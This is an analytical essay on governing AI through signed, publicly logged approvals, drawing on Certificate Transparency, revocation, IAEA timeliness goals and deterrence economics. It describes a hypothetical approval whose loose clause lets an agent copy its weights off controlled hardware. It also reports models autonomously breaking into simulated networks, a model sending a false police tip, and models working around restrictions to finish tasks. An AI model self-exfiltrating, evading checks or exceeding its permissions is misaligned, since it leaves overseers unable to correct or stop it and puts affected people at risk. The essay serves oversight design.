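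Some domain owners have caught bad certificates quickly. On the evening of September 14, 2015, Thawte, a CA owned by the security company Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs, discussed it with Symantec and published an account on September 18 (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Google therefore noticed it in less than four days, and probably much less, since that time also included the discussions with Symantec.

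Facebook's own monitor was even faster. The Hacker News (2016), a security news site unrelated to the forum where the Fina certificates surfaced, reported that the monitor immediately detected certificates that Let's Encrypt had issued for several fb.com addresses. Outside companies host some of Facebook's blogs and event sites, so even after an instant alert, the security team may have to ask around to find out whether a certificate was authorized.

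Both companies had built their own tools and had security teams to respond. But money and expertise, which Cloudflare had plenty of, don't guarantee that anyone will watch. At Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, jvehent's *Monitor the Certificate Transparency log for unexpected issuance of certificates* proposed watching the logs for Mozilla's own sites. Mozilla took about three years to close the task as done.

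Some errors can be detected without the owner's help. In June 2023, Let's Encrypt issued 645 certificates that didn't work in Chrome or Safari. Ayer, who runs an independent monitor, detected the problem and explains how in agwa.name's *The Story Behind Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime* (2023). He didn't need to know who had ordered the certificates, because they were technically faulty. Similarly, some logs of device software list the source code along with a hash of the finished program, so anyone can rebuild the program and check that the hash matches, as transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points out. But only the owner of a site can say whether she wanted a certificate for it.

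### Who would read AI approvals

Approval 217 would be harder to judge than any of these. Anyone could check mechanically that the authority had signed it and that it was in the log. But nobody would have a private record that settled whether it was bad, like the shop owner's record of the certificates she ordered. A reader would have to study the definition of "maintenance transfers", work out what an agent could do under it and persuade other people that this was dangerous.

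It is also unclear who would take the trouble to study a specification. Cloudflare had an obvious reason to look for a certificate for 1.1.1.1, since the address belongs to it, yet it missed one for months. A specification that endangers everyone doesn't identify any particular party with a similar reason to check it. Each reader would have to do all the work of studying it for only a small part of the benefit.

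Game theorists study a simple version of this problem called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n organisations would each lose b if a bad approval went unread, and that any one of them could prevent this by spending c to read it, where c is less than b. They are all alike and decide independently. In equilibrium, each skips the reading with a probability q at which reading and skipping cost the same on average:

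c = b × q^(n−1)

The chance that all of them skip it is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If reading costs a tenth of what each organisation would lose, the chance that nobody reads the approval is 1% with two organisations, about 8% with ten and almost 10% with a hundred. Adding potential readers raises this chance because each relies more on the others. If reading costs more than any single organisation would lose, nobody reads the approval.

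These numbers are only an illustration, because real organisations differ and can agree to share the work. Some would have their own reasons to read the log. A rival developer might want to expose a lax approval, though it might also keep quiet in the hope of getting the same exemption. If several states held the signing keys, each would want to know what the others had signed. An insurer that covered AI accidents would have money at stake. But none of these has as direct an interest as a company whose name is on a forged certificate.

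One big advantage of AI approvals over certificates is that there would be far fewer of them. An authority that spends weeks on each review might publish a few entries a month, compared with millions of certificate entries a day on the web. A monitor could download all the approvals in seconds, and nobody would need to search by name. Almost all of the noticing time, N, would be spent understanding what each approval allowed.

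Software could help with some of this. Because specifications are mathematical, an authority could attach a proof that a new one permits nothing the previous one prohibited. Monitors could check these proofs automatically and alert human reviewers only when a proof was missing, much as Cloudflare now emails its customers only about certificates it can't match. Approval 217 would trigger an alert because it allows transfers that the old rule banned, which makes such a proof impossible. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the exemption was safe, and many legitimate approvals would also trigger alerts because they relax some rule. An approval that repeated a mistake already in the previous specification would not trigger an alert.

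AI systems could also read the specifications, much faster than people can. But someone trying to get a bad clause past them could first test different wordings on the same systems, just as an attacker could have tried odd capitalization on Entrust's search.

The most direct solution is to pay people to read the entries. The authority's funders could hire independent reviewers for every approval, or offer a reward to whoever first reported a serious flaw. A reward avoids the volunteer's dilemma by giving one person a strong reason to look, but the reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. In September 2025, Cloudflare received two correct reports about the Fina certificates through its channel for outside security reports, and misfiled both.

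## Withdrawing a bad approval, and the harm done first

Once someone who can act on a report receives it, the authority still has to withdraw the approval, and the withdrawal has to reach every device. In the Approval 217 example this took seven days, longer than publication and noticing combined. On the web it can take less than a day or more than a year.

### From a report to a refusal

Suppose the shop owner has found a forged certificate for her site. Getting rid of it takes five steps:

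1. She reports it to the CA that signed it.
2. The CA's staff investigate and decide to revoke it.
3. The CA adds the certificate's serial number to its revocation list, a signed public list of certificates it has withdrawn.
4. Browsers fetch the list, or a shorter version that the browser's maker has compiled.
5. When someone next presents the certificate, the browser finds it on the list and refuses to connect.

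Korzhitskii and colleagues treat revocation time as the sum of the times taken to deliver the request, process it and update the certificate's status. They propose a "postcertificate", a revocation request that the certificate's holder puts in a public log, where the CA would have to look for it. Outsiders could also see from the log how long the CA took to respond. But their sum ends when the CA publishes the new status, so it leaves out the last two steps.

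The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, sets deadlines for the CA's part. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, in the version that took effect in June 2026, include these:

| What the CA learns | Time allowed to revoke |
|---|---|
| The holder wants the certificate revoked, or never authorised the request for it | 24 hours |
| Someone has stolen the private key, or the check on who controls the address was unreliable | 24 hours |
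| The certificate breaks the Forum's rules, contains false information or has a history of misuse | 5 days, though the CA should aim for 24 hours |
| Someone has misused a subordinate CA's certificate, which lets its holder sign other certificates | 7 days |

For ordinary certificates, revocation time is measured from when the CA receives the report to when it publishes the revocation. The CA must also send its preliminary findings within 24 hours to whoever complained.

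Subordinate CA certificates are the most powerful and have the longest revocation deadline, presumably because revoking one also disables all the legitimate certificates it has signed. An AI approval that thousands of devices relied on would create the same pressure to delay withdrawal.

These deadlines apply to the CA but not to the software that has to refuse the certificate. The Forum says browsers should check for revocation but doesn't require it. Some software checks by asking the CA for a signed statement that a certificate is still good, which can stay valid for up to ten days. If a device saved one just before the CA revoked the certificate on the fifth day, the device could keep accepting the certificate until 15 days after the report without anyone breaking a rule.

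Many programs never check whether a certificate has been revoked. After the DigiNotar breach, Mozilla stopped trusting the company and Google blocked its keys in Chrome. But *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) explains that other programs often use a browser maker's list of trusted CAs without supporting its special blocking mechanisms. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) cites large-scale measurements showing that browsers also enforce revocation so unevenly that a certificate can remain usable long after someone steals its key.

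### Late revocations and missing ones

CAs often miss their deadlines for revoking certificates, though good counts are hard to find. Sectigo's *Bugzilla* (2024), an advertisement for a webinar, counted more than 25 new incident reports about CAs in March and April 2024, over ten times the usual rate, and called delayed and refused revocations the most notable problem. Sectigo sells certificates itself, so it is not a neutral source, but others were complaining too. *DELAYED REVOCATION IS TOO COMMON*, a message to a Mozilla mailing list, objects that CAs merely ask customers to replace faulty certificates when they can. One major CA reportedly suggested no date for replacing them.

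Individual reports show some of what goes wrong. In *Telekom Security*, Essing reports that the German CA of that name missed the five-day limit because some customers hadn't replaced their certificates. In *HARICA*, dzacharo (2025) describes a Greek CA that was late revoking 43 email certificates. It handled batches of fewer than 50 by hand, first assigning the job to a specialist. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*, Microsoft admitted that it had missed the five-day limit and still hadn't revoked the certificates.

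Some of these faults were harmless. Telekom Security had failed to mark one field as critical, and taking working sites offline over that would probably have done more damage than leaving the certificates in place. A CA that is slow to deal with a technical fault might still act quickly on a forgery, and Fina took only 18 hours to act after Cloudflare told it about the certificates for 1.1.1.1. In all the late cases, revocation hurts customers who did nothing wrong. If companies had spent a month building products on Approval 217, many of their programs would violate the older, stricter rule, and the companies affected would all ask for more time.

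In *VOTING PERIOD*, Wilson (2025) proposed requiring every CA to have a plan for revoking a large share of its certificates at once and to test that plan every year. The Forum adopted the rule, and CAs have had to describe their plans publicly since December 2025.

Other certificates stay valid because nobody asks the CA to revoke them. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) looked at certificates that had outlived the registration of the web addresses they covered. CAs had revoked 3.9% of the about 642,000 certificates whose addresses nobody had registered again, and only 11.6% of the about 33,000 whose addresses had a new owner, even though a holder of the old certificate might be able to impersonate that owner.

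Apple's system for Mac software is a closer parallel to AI approvals, because its certificates help determine which programs a computer will run. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) analysed 857 revoked certificates associated with Mac malware. Apple had revoked half of them within about a day of issuing them, but the average was 161 days, and a tenth lasted 576 days or more. These figures include the time it took to notice the malware, and they exclude any certificates that Apple never revoked. An authority with a similar record could truthfully say that it typically withdrew bad approvals within about a day, even though some stayed in use for over a year.

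### Letting approvals expire

Another option is to make approvals so short-lived that revocation hardly matters. A certificate contains its own expiry date, so the CA doesn't have to send anyone a message to end it. The CA/Browser Forum cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate to 200 days in March 2026, and the limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, and the Forum doesn't require CAs to revoke certificates with such short lifetimes.

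If an authority relies on expiry alone, R is the time left on the approval when the authority decides not to renew it. If that decision is equally likely to come at any point in the approval's lifetime, R averages half the lifetime, or about 23 days for a 47-day certificate and a little over three days for a 160-hour one. A revocation that works within hours is faster, but expiry still ends the approval if revocation fails.

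How much expiry helps also depends on how the bad approval came about. If a thief used a stolen key once, the real authority won't renew the approval, so it will lapse even if nobody notices it. But if the authority signed Approval 217 because it misread a clause, it will probably renew the approval every week without rereading it. Shorter lifetimes wouldn't have stopped Fina from making more test certificates, either. In such cases expiry limits R but doesn't shorten the noticing time, N.

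### Devices whose owners don't want the news

A web browser protects its user by refusing forged certificates, so she has good reason to let it receive revocation lists. The owner of a proof-checking GPU, however, may benefit from the bad approval. He controls the chip's network connection, so he can block the revocation list or unplug the cable.

The chip must then either keep using the last list it received, which lets the owner use the bad approval indefinitely, or stop once its information is too old. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tests the second approach in software that controls what AI agents may do on cloud services. The software checked for revocations every five seconds and began refusing every request no more than 5.2 seconds after a revocation took effect. In 1,000 tests that cut it off from the revocation service, it refused requests once its saved information had expired.

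So R can be a matter of seconds for devices that are online and designed to stop if they can't confirm an approval is still valid. A chip held by an uncooperative owner is harder to deal with, because it needs a clock the owner can't turn back, or some other measure of how long it has gone without a renewal, such as a count of the calculations it has done. It also has to recheck the approval while a program is running. If it checks only when the program starts, an agent launched under Approval 217 on Monday could still be running weeks after the authority withdrew the approval.

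Stopping when in doubt can also cause harm. If approvals lasted one day, a two-day failure at the authority would shut down every device that relied on it, including any in use at a hospital. Longer approvals would keep devices running through such failures, but would also give the owner of a disconnected chip more time to use a bad approval. Devices could go back to the previous specification instead of shutting down, but only for programs that have a proof under it. Anyone whose program needed the new exemption would have to rewrite the program.

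### What withdrawal can't undo

Some harm ends when devices refuse the approval. If a bad specification lets programs use more electricity than they should, the waste grows each day until the approval is withdrawn.

Other harm stops growing but can't be reversed. DigiNotar's revocation of its google.com certificate protected future emails for people whose browsers checked for revocation, but whoever had intercepted earlier emails could still read them. The same was true of messages intercepted from jabber.ru users.

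Approval 217 is worse, because the harm can continue without the approval. Once the agent has copied its weights to an outside server, the copy can run on ordinary chips that never check for approvals. Transferring one terabyte of weights, about the size of a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. The authority could then withdraw the approval from every controlled device without affecting the copy.

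What matters, then, is whether the exposure window is shorter than the time needed to do serious harm. Call that time H, and start counting when devices first accept the approval. A log combined with revocation can prevent the harm only if

W < H

The same authority could pass this test for one approval and fail it for another. Suppose a bad approval permits a forbidden training run that takes 60 days. With the 11-day window in the example, devices would stop the run before it was a fifth complete, leaving the owner with a partly trained model that might still be worth something. If the bad approval instead permitted copying weights, an 11-day window would be more than a thousand times too long to prevent the harm.

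An authority can also try to make H longer. If a data centre's outgoing connection could carry only 100 kilobytes per second, copying a terabyte would take about 116 days. But that limit would have to be separate from the specification, or the bad approval could remove it.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have used a version of this test for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting material from civilian nuclear plants to make bombs. It aims for "timely detection", and judges what is timely by how quickly someone could use the material.

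The agency starts with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. For plutonium this is eight kilograms. The conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, not counting transport or final assembly. The timeliness goal is the agency's target for how soon it should detect a diversion. IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines both:

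| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or as chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the conversion times assume a well-prepared country, one that already has the facilities it needs, has practised on dummy parts and has built and tested the non-nuclear components. Only the final step remains once it takes the material. For Approval 217, the equivalent assumption would be that someone has already rented the outside servers and tested the transfer. H would then include only the 13 minutes of copying, not the weeks of preparation.

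Detection time is supposed to roughly match conversion time, but the goal is longer for the most dangerous materials. A country could turn stolen plutonium metal into weapon parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the IAEA's target date for noticing the theft. The IAEA sometimes accepts even longer detection times in countries where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear activity exists. In practice, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the agency's overall evaluations give more weight to whether inspectors can account for the full quantity of material than to how fast they detect a theft.

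Another criticism is that a warning is of little use without a response. If detecting the diversion takes as long as building the weapon parts, other countries have no time left to act. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued more broadly in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?" that discovering a violation achieves little unless the violator then suffers for it. Even an early warning may not be enough. North Korea openly expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, and other governments had almost four years to respond before it tested its first bomb in October 2006.

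Unlike the IAEA's timeliness goal, W includes the response. The IAEA can only report what it finds and leave the response to governments. An AI authority can withdraw an approval, and hardware that works as designed will then stop the program without further negotiation. But someone still has to sign the withdrawal, and the response becomes political again if the authority is corrupt or a state with a veto wants to keep the bad approval.

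### How fast AI systems can act

For some kinds of harm, H is now a matter of hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate weak point. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50.

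At its median speed, GPT-6.2 Astra would have time for 17 such break-ins in a row during the 11-day window for Approval 217. It would have time for one even in the 24 hours that a CA has to revoke a forged certificate.

A real company might be harder to break into. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no security team watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start and that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. The missing safeguards matter less here, because a bad approval could permit a model without them. Defenders who noticed the intrusion could slow or stop it, but they would have to act within hours.

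These times are also falling quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break all the way through an easier simulated network, though the AI Security Institute found that it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. The institute also tracks the longest security tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to finish a task that might take an expert 12 hours.

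Conversion times for plutonium depend on chemistry and metalworking, so the IAEA can use the same figures for decades. An estimate of H for an AI system might be badly out of date within a year.

People can take far longer to notice what an AI system has done than the system took to do it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, suggesting it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

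The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. So a spam filter or a sceptical reader had stopped it long before Anthropic's review reached the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it found, which also included running commands on a server through a software flaw, had "minimal real-world impact". But in most of them the model had worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. A model that does this might well exploit a loose definition of "maintenance transfers", even if nobody had planned for it to.

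Neither case involved a signing authority, or a single approval that many devices accepted at once. Still, the results from Zero Energy suggest that many copies working at once would break in sooner than one. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts. If 12 copies had started together and worked as those attempts did, the first would have broken in after 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the median time. With thousands of devices running under the same approval, H would depend on the fastest copy. The speedup might be smaller, because identical models could get stuck at the same obstacle. Thousands of simultaneous attacks would also be much easier to notice than one.

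Stopping them would also be harder. Anthropic was running the model that sent the false tip, so after its review it could cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations on its own. Under a shared approval, the devices might belong to hundreds of companies in dozens of countries, and an agent that needed only 13 minutes to copy itself could do so from whichever device received the withdrawal last.

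## When the prospect of exposure deters

Suppose a developer offers an official at the signing authority $50,000 to sign Approval 217. She knows that the approval will go into a public log, and that an agent may copy itself to outside servers before anyone understands the clause about "maintenance transfers". If she cares only about herself, she will ignore that harm but worry about whether somebody will eventually work out what she did and punish her. A log that is too slow to prevent the harm might therefore still stop her from signing.

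### The signer's calculation

Let G be what the signer gains from the bad approval, S the penalty, and p the probability that someone detects the approval, traces it to her and punishes her. T is the number of years between the signature and the punishment, and r is the rate at which she discounts the future. The prospect of exposure deters a purely self-interested signer if

p × S × e^(−rT) > G

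The factor e^(−rT) shrinks the penalty the longer it takes to arrive, because most people would rather lose money in two years than today.

Take the bribe as G = 50 and the penalty as S = 200, both in thousands of dollars. The penalty might consist of a fine, her lost salary and whatever her reputation is worth to her. With r at 10% a year, the left side comes to:

| Probability of punishment, p | Lag, T | Expected penalty | More than the bribe of 50? |
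|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 100 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 82 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 7 years | Just under 50 | No |
| 0.2 | None | 40 | No |

So late detection weakens deterrence much less than missed detection does. The lag has to reach almost seven years before it weakens deterrence as much as halving p. Fina's longest-lasting certificate for 1.1.1.1 went unreported for 99 days, and a lag that long would reduce the penalty by less than 3%.

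Logs suit this kind of deterrence because they keep the evidence. An official who signs a bad approval has to worry about anyone who might read it in the years afterwards, including people with much better AI tools than existed when she signed it.

Delay weakens deterrence more if it also changes the other terms. Suppose she has a one-in-four chance each year of moving somewhere the authority can't reach her. The chance that she is still within reach after two years is only 56%, which cuts the expected penalty from 82 to 46, less than the bribe. The gain can also grow with delay. If the developer pays her 1 for every day that the approval works, she has collected 99 after 99 days, while the expected penalty has fallen only from 100 to 97. Some people also discount the future much more steeply. At a discount rate of 100% a year, a penalty two years away deters 86% less than an immediate one.

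The calculation is a simple version of the one in Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment and U a person's utility, then

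expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone indifferent to risk, only the product p × f matters, so a 50% chance of losing 200 deters her exactly as much as a 5% chance of losing 2,000. Becker points out that this makes harsh, rare punishment look cheaper, since police and courts cost money and heavier fines don't. But the official may not have 2,000 to lose. If the most she can lose is 200, deterring a bribe of 50 requires p to be above 0.25, and no value of p will deter a bribe of 300.

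### Certainty, severity and speed

Research on ordinary crime also suggests working on p before S. In *Deterrence*, which builds on his 2013 review of the evidence, the criminologist Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US Justice Department summary of the 2013 review, calls certainty "vastly more powerful".

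In the studies Nagin trusts most, longer sentences have a modest deterrent effect at best. Young people in Florida face much harsher punishment once they turn 18 and move to the adult courts, but researchers looking for a sudden drop in offending at that age found almost none. California's "three strikes" law had a somewhat larger effect. People who already had two strikes, and so risked 25 years or more in prison for another serious offence, had arrest rates about 20% lower than a similar group with one. Even so, the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

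A randomised trial on unpaid court fines found that the imminent threat of a short time in jail was very effective at getting people to pay. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin takes the name as a reminder that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows. A transparency log can't impose that consequence.

There is much less evidence on the speed of punishment. It is hard to measure, and even the theory is unclear. Everyone would rather pay a fine later, but someone facing prison might reasonably prefer to serve the sentence sooner. The factor e^(−rT) therefore fits a fine better than a prison sentence. It also fits dismissal, since a corrupt official keeps drawing her salary until somebody fires her.

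Nagin treats certainty as a chain of probabilities. The signer's p is likewise the chance that someone detects the approval, times the chance that they can then trace it to her, times the chance that anyone then punishes her. If each of these is 80%, p is 51%. If each is 60%, p is 22%, and the expected penalty of 43 no longer outweighs the bribe. A log mainly raises the chance of detection, but it also raises the chance of tracing the approval to her if the entry records who signed.

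Someone who is arrested may also lose friends, work and standing before any formal punishment, and Nagin suggests that these informal losses may do far more harm than the official penalties. An authority that depends on other people's trust is particularly vulnerable to such losses. A CA can't sell certificates that browsers reject, so losing the browser makers' confidence could harm it more than any fine.

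Most of this research concerns street crime, often committed by young men acting in a hurry. A reviewer who spends weeks on a specification has more time to weigh the consequences and usually more to lose, which should make her easier to deter. But she also has time to plan how to avoid blame.

### Cheating only when it looks safe

Cryptographers design some systems for people who weigh the risk of getting caught. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell consider parties who want to compute something together without revealing their data, such as two companies finding out which customers they share. Some earlier designs assumed that everyone would follow the rules, which gave weak protection. Others assumed that cheaters would try anything, which made the computation too slow for most practical uses. In 2007 Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle case, the covert adversary,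 who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. They had in mind companies and institutions that couldn't risk the embarrassment.

The "deterrence factor", written ε, is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In the basic method, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation. The other party opens one at random to inspect it and uses the remaining copy. Someone who rigs one copy goes undetected half the time, so ε is 1/2. If there are ten copies and nine are opened, ε rises to 9/10. Even then the guarantee "does not preclude successful cheating", because one rigged computation in ten still goes through.

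The factor measures detection relative to how often a party cheats. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a party who cheats 1% of the time and so could not be caught in more than 1% of all computations. For AI approvals, the corresponding number would be the share of bad approvals that someone exposes. That share would be hard to estimate, because an unnoticed bad approval would look like a good one in the records.

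CT sets no minimum chance of detection, because it lets anyone read a log but doesn't require anyone to. An authority's overseers could create a minimum by commissioning independent reviews of a random half of its approvals. If reviewers caught 80% of the bad approvals they read, each bad approval would have at least a 40% chance of detection. With S at 200 and punishment certain after detection, the expected penalty would be 80, enough to deter the $50,000 bribe.

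On the web, repeated use of a forged certificate also adds to the risk. Treitz gives the formula for Chrome's spot checks. If browsers check each use with probability p, and an attacker uses forged certificates n times, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each target has, for example, a 1% chance of exposing the attack, an attacker who targets three people runs a 3% risk of exposure, and one who targets 300 runs a 95% risk. This calculation applies only if the checks are independent, so repeated readings of Approval 217 by reviewers with the same training would help less.

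### Proof that convinces a stranger

Catching a cheater may have no consequences if the person who catches him can't prove it. Asharov and Orlandi point out this gap in covert security in *Calling out Cheaters*. If Alice cheats and Bob notices, he can't convince a judge, because he could have made up the whole record. Alice loses only Bob's good opinion, which may not matter to her if she is a powerful company and he is an ordinary citizen. Asharov and Orlandi therefore add a certificate of cheating that anyone can check and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party.

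They also work out how much this helps. Let U_h be Alice's payoff from honesty, U_c from successful cheating and U_f from a failed attempt. Honesty pays if

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f)

Suppose the signer gets 0 if she is honest and 50 if she takes the bribe. If only one person finds out what she did, she loses 60 and ends up with −10, so the chance of detection must be above 83% to deter her. If there is public proof, she loses 200 and ends up with −150, so a chance above 25% is enough.

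Even if everyone has to sign their messages, a cheater who sees that his next reply will incriminate him can stop replying, which leaves the other side with a suspicion but no evidence. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this by making him sign answers to every possible check before he knows which one he will face. Devices that require proof of publication do something similar, because a signer can't get a working approval without first leaving evidence of it in the log.

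A log entry is good but incomplete evidence. It shows that someone used the authority's key to sign a particular text, but not which official used it, whether she understood the clause, or whether a thief had stolen the key.

Treitz's September 2026 analysis examines exactly whom CT can blame. It defines accountability strictly, as identifying every party whose misbehaviour caused the problem and no party that behaved properly. Punishment is left to others. The model includes CAs, logs, monitors and browsers, and a program called Tamarin searches for ways that an attacker who controls the network, but can't break the cryptography, could escape blame or shift it. Treitz compares several arrangements by who has to be honest before the evidence reliably convicts a CA that issued a false certificate:

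| Arrangement | Who must be honest |
|---|---|
| CAs alone | An outside checker who knows the truth about each certificate |
| CT | The monitor and the logs |
| CT, with browsers sharing the signed roots they receive | The monitor and the logs |
| CT, with browsers sending certificates to a monitor | The monitor |
| The same, with signed receipts from the monitor | Neither, if the site's owner gets the receipt |

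In ordinary CT, a corrupt log can hide the entry, leaving the monitor with no evidence against the CA. Sharing roots exposes a log that shows different versions to different people. But a root doesn't contain the CA's signature, so the monitor can blame the log without knowing whether the CA did anything wrong. If browsers send in the certificates they receive, as some Chrome browsers do, the monitor has the CA's signature even if the log hides the entry. It can also blame the log for breaking its promise to publish.

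A monitor can also "sleep", meaning it receives a false certificate and does nothing. Nobody can blame it, because outsiders can't tell whether it ignored the certificate or never received it. Treitz proposes that the monitor sign a receipt for each certificate a browser sends it. If the site's owner later finds the false certificate in use, and has a receipt for it but got no warning, she can prove that the monitor failed to warn her.

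The receipt still has to reach the right owner, and finding that owner is the problem certificates were supposed to solve. Treitz doesn't present receipts as a finished proposal, and thinks it more realistic for owners to pose as ordinary users and test their monitors at random.

Signed receipts would be easier to use for AI approvals because the log would gain only a few entries a month. The authority could require each paid reviewer to sign a receipt for every specification and a verdict by a set date. A reviewer who missed the loophole in Approval 217 couldn't claim never to have seen the specification. The receipt wouldn't prove that she had read it carefully, but her signed verdict would be on record if somebody else found the flaw.

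Treitz's model also assumes that the site's owner has told the monitor which certificates are genuine. For AI approvals, the authority could come closest to this by publishing its own rules in the log. Anyone could then show that Approval 217 breaks the rule against copying weights to outside servers, and the argument would be about whether the official knew it did.

### Signers whom exposure doesn't deter

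The inequality assumes that the signer can refuse, expects to lose something and knows she is doing wrong. Many bad approvals would come from people who don't fit that description.

The prospect of exposure may not deter an official who is under threat. Suppose a security service will imprison her for refusing to sign, and she values avoiding prison at 300 and avoiding exposure at 200. She will then sign even if exposure is certain, so any deterrence has to work on whoever gave the order. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, an analysis of the jabber.ru wiretap, says a state was likely behind it and warns that a state might also force a certificate authority to issue a false certificate.

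A thief with a stolen key can choose not to sign a bad approval, but the log entry would show the authority's name rather than his, so his chance of punishment may be close to zero even if a monitor spots the approval within minutes. An official who has misread a clause isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, because she thinks the approval is sound.

Other signers act knowingly but have too little to lose for exposure to deter them. A small non-profit authority with $2 million in the bank can't pay for $2 billion of damage, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt it, increasing them doesn't deter it further. A state may be beyond the reach of any court. Other governments could still retaliate, but they would first have to find the evidence persuasive, and they might hold back if they need the state's cooperation on something else.

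The most dangerous signer expects to gain enough power to escape punishment. Tegmark and Omohundro worry about a technology company taking over its own government, and a bad approval might be a step in such a plan. If the plan succeeds, nobody can punish the company. A 60% chance of success reduces the expected penalty in the example from 100 to 40, and control of the government would be worth far more than 50. Late detection works well against bribery but is useless here, because the evidence may come to light only after the courts have lost their power.

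### Care and cost

Supporters of logs can reply that exposure still influences some of these people. It can't deter an honest mistake, but it can make an official check her work. Suppose a second review takes time and trouble equivalent to a penalty of 1, and cuts the chance of a bad approval from 3% to 1%. If a bad approval carries an expected penalty of 100, the review saves her 2 on average and is worth doing. At an expected penalty of 40, it saves her only 0.8, and she will skip it. An authority has a motive to guard its keys for the same reason. But punishing honest errors too heavily might also tempt officials to hide them or refuse to approve anything.

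Exposure also makes an attack riskier, because a thief who has to publish each approval before using it could lose the stolen key as soon as anyone notices. The jabber.ru analysis makes a similar argument about governments, which are often reluctant to draw attention to their spying. It advises people who run sensitive services to spread their suppliers across countries that don't cooperate with one another, so that no single state can coerce them all. An AI authority could choose its keyholders and the operators of its log mirrors in the same way.

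Public logs did not deter the interceptors in the jabber.ru case, which is a reason not to rely on the prospect of exposure. The interceptors may have judged, correctly, that the target wasn't checking the logs. According to the same analysis, even a successful probe of a service detects an interception only after it may already have harmed users.

### Liability after harm or regulation before it

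Economists have long compared punishing people for harm with restricting what they may do beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. It concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints. Its companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that it is generally best to use both, since regulators lack knowledge and a lawsuit is a weaker threat to people who might escape it or be unable to pay.

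An AI signing authority is a kind of regulator, because it decides what developers may run. But if only a log and the threat of punishment restrain the authority, it is itself subject only to something like liability. Regulating it would require someone who could check or block its approvals before devices accepted them.

The best argument for leaving the decision to the authority is that its staff probably understand the system better than an outside reviewer would, since they may have spent weeks with the developer and seen confidential tests. Publishing the specification narrows this gap. For example, an outsider could notice the loose definition in Approval 217 without access to the model.

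An authority's limited ability to pay greatly weakens deterrence. If a bad approval could cause harm of 1,000 and the authority can lose at most 200, it has reason to take only a fifth of the harm into account, even if it is certain to be caught. Insurance could raise the amount available to victims, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe on the scale that Tegmark and Omohundro fear.

The chance that the authority would escape a lawsuit is another reason to act early, though a log reduces that chance because the signed entry would prove that the authority had approved the specification. A victim would still have to show that the AI that harmed her descended from an agent running under Approval 217, perhaps after it had passed through servers in several countries. If the authority belonged to a government, the law might not let her sue it.

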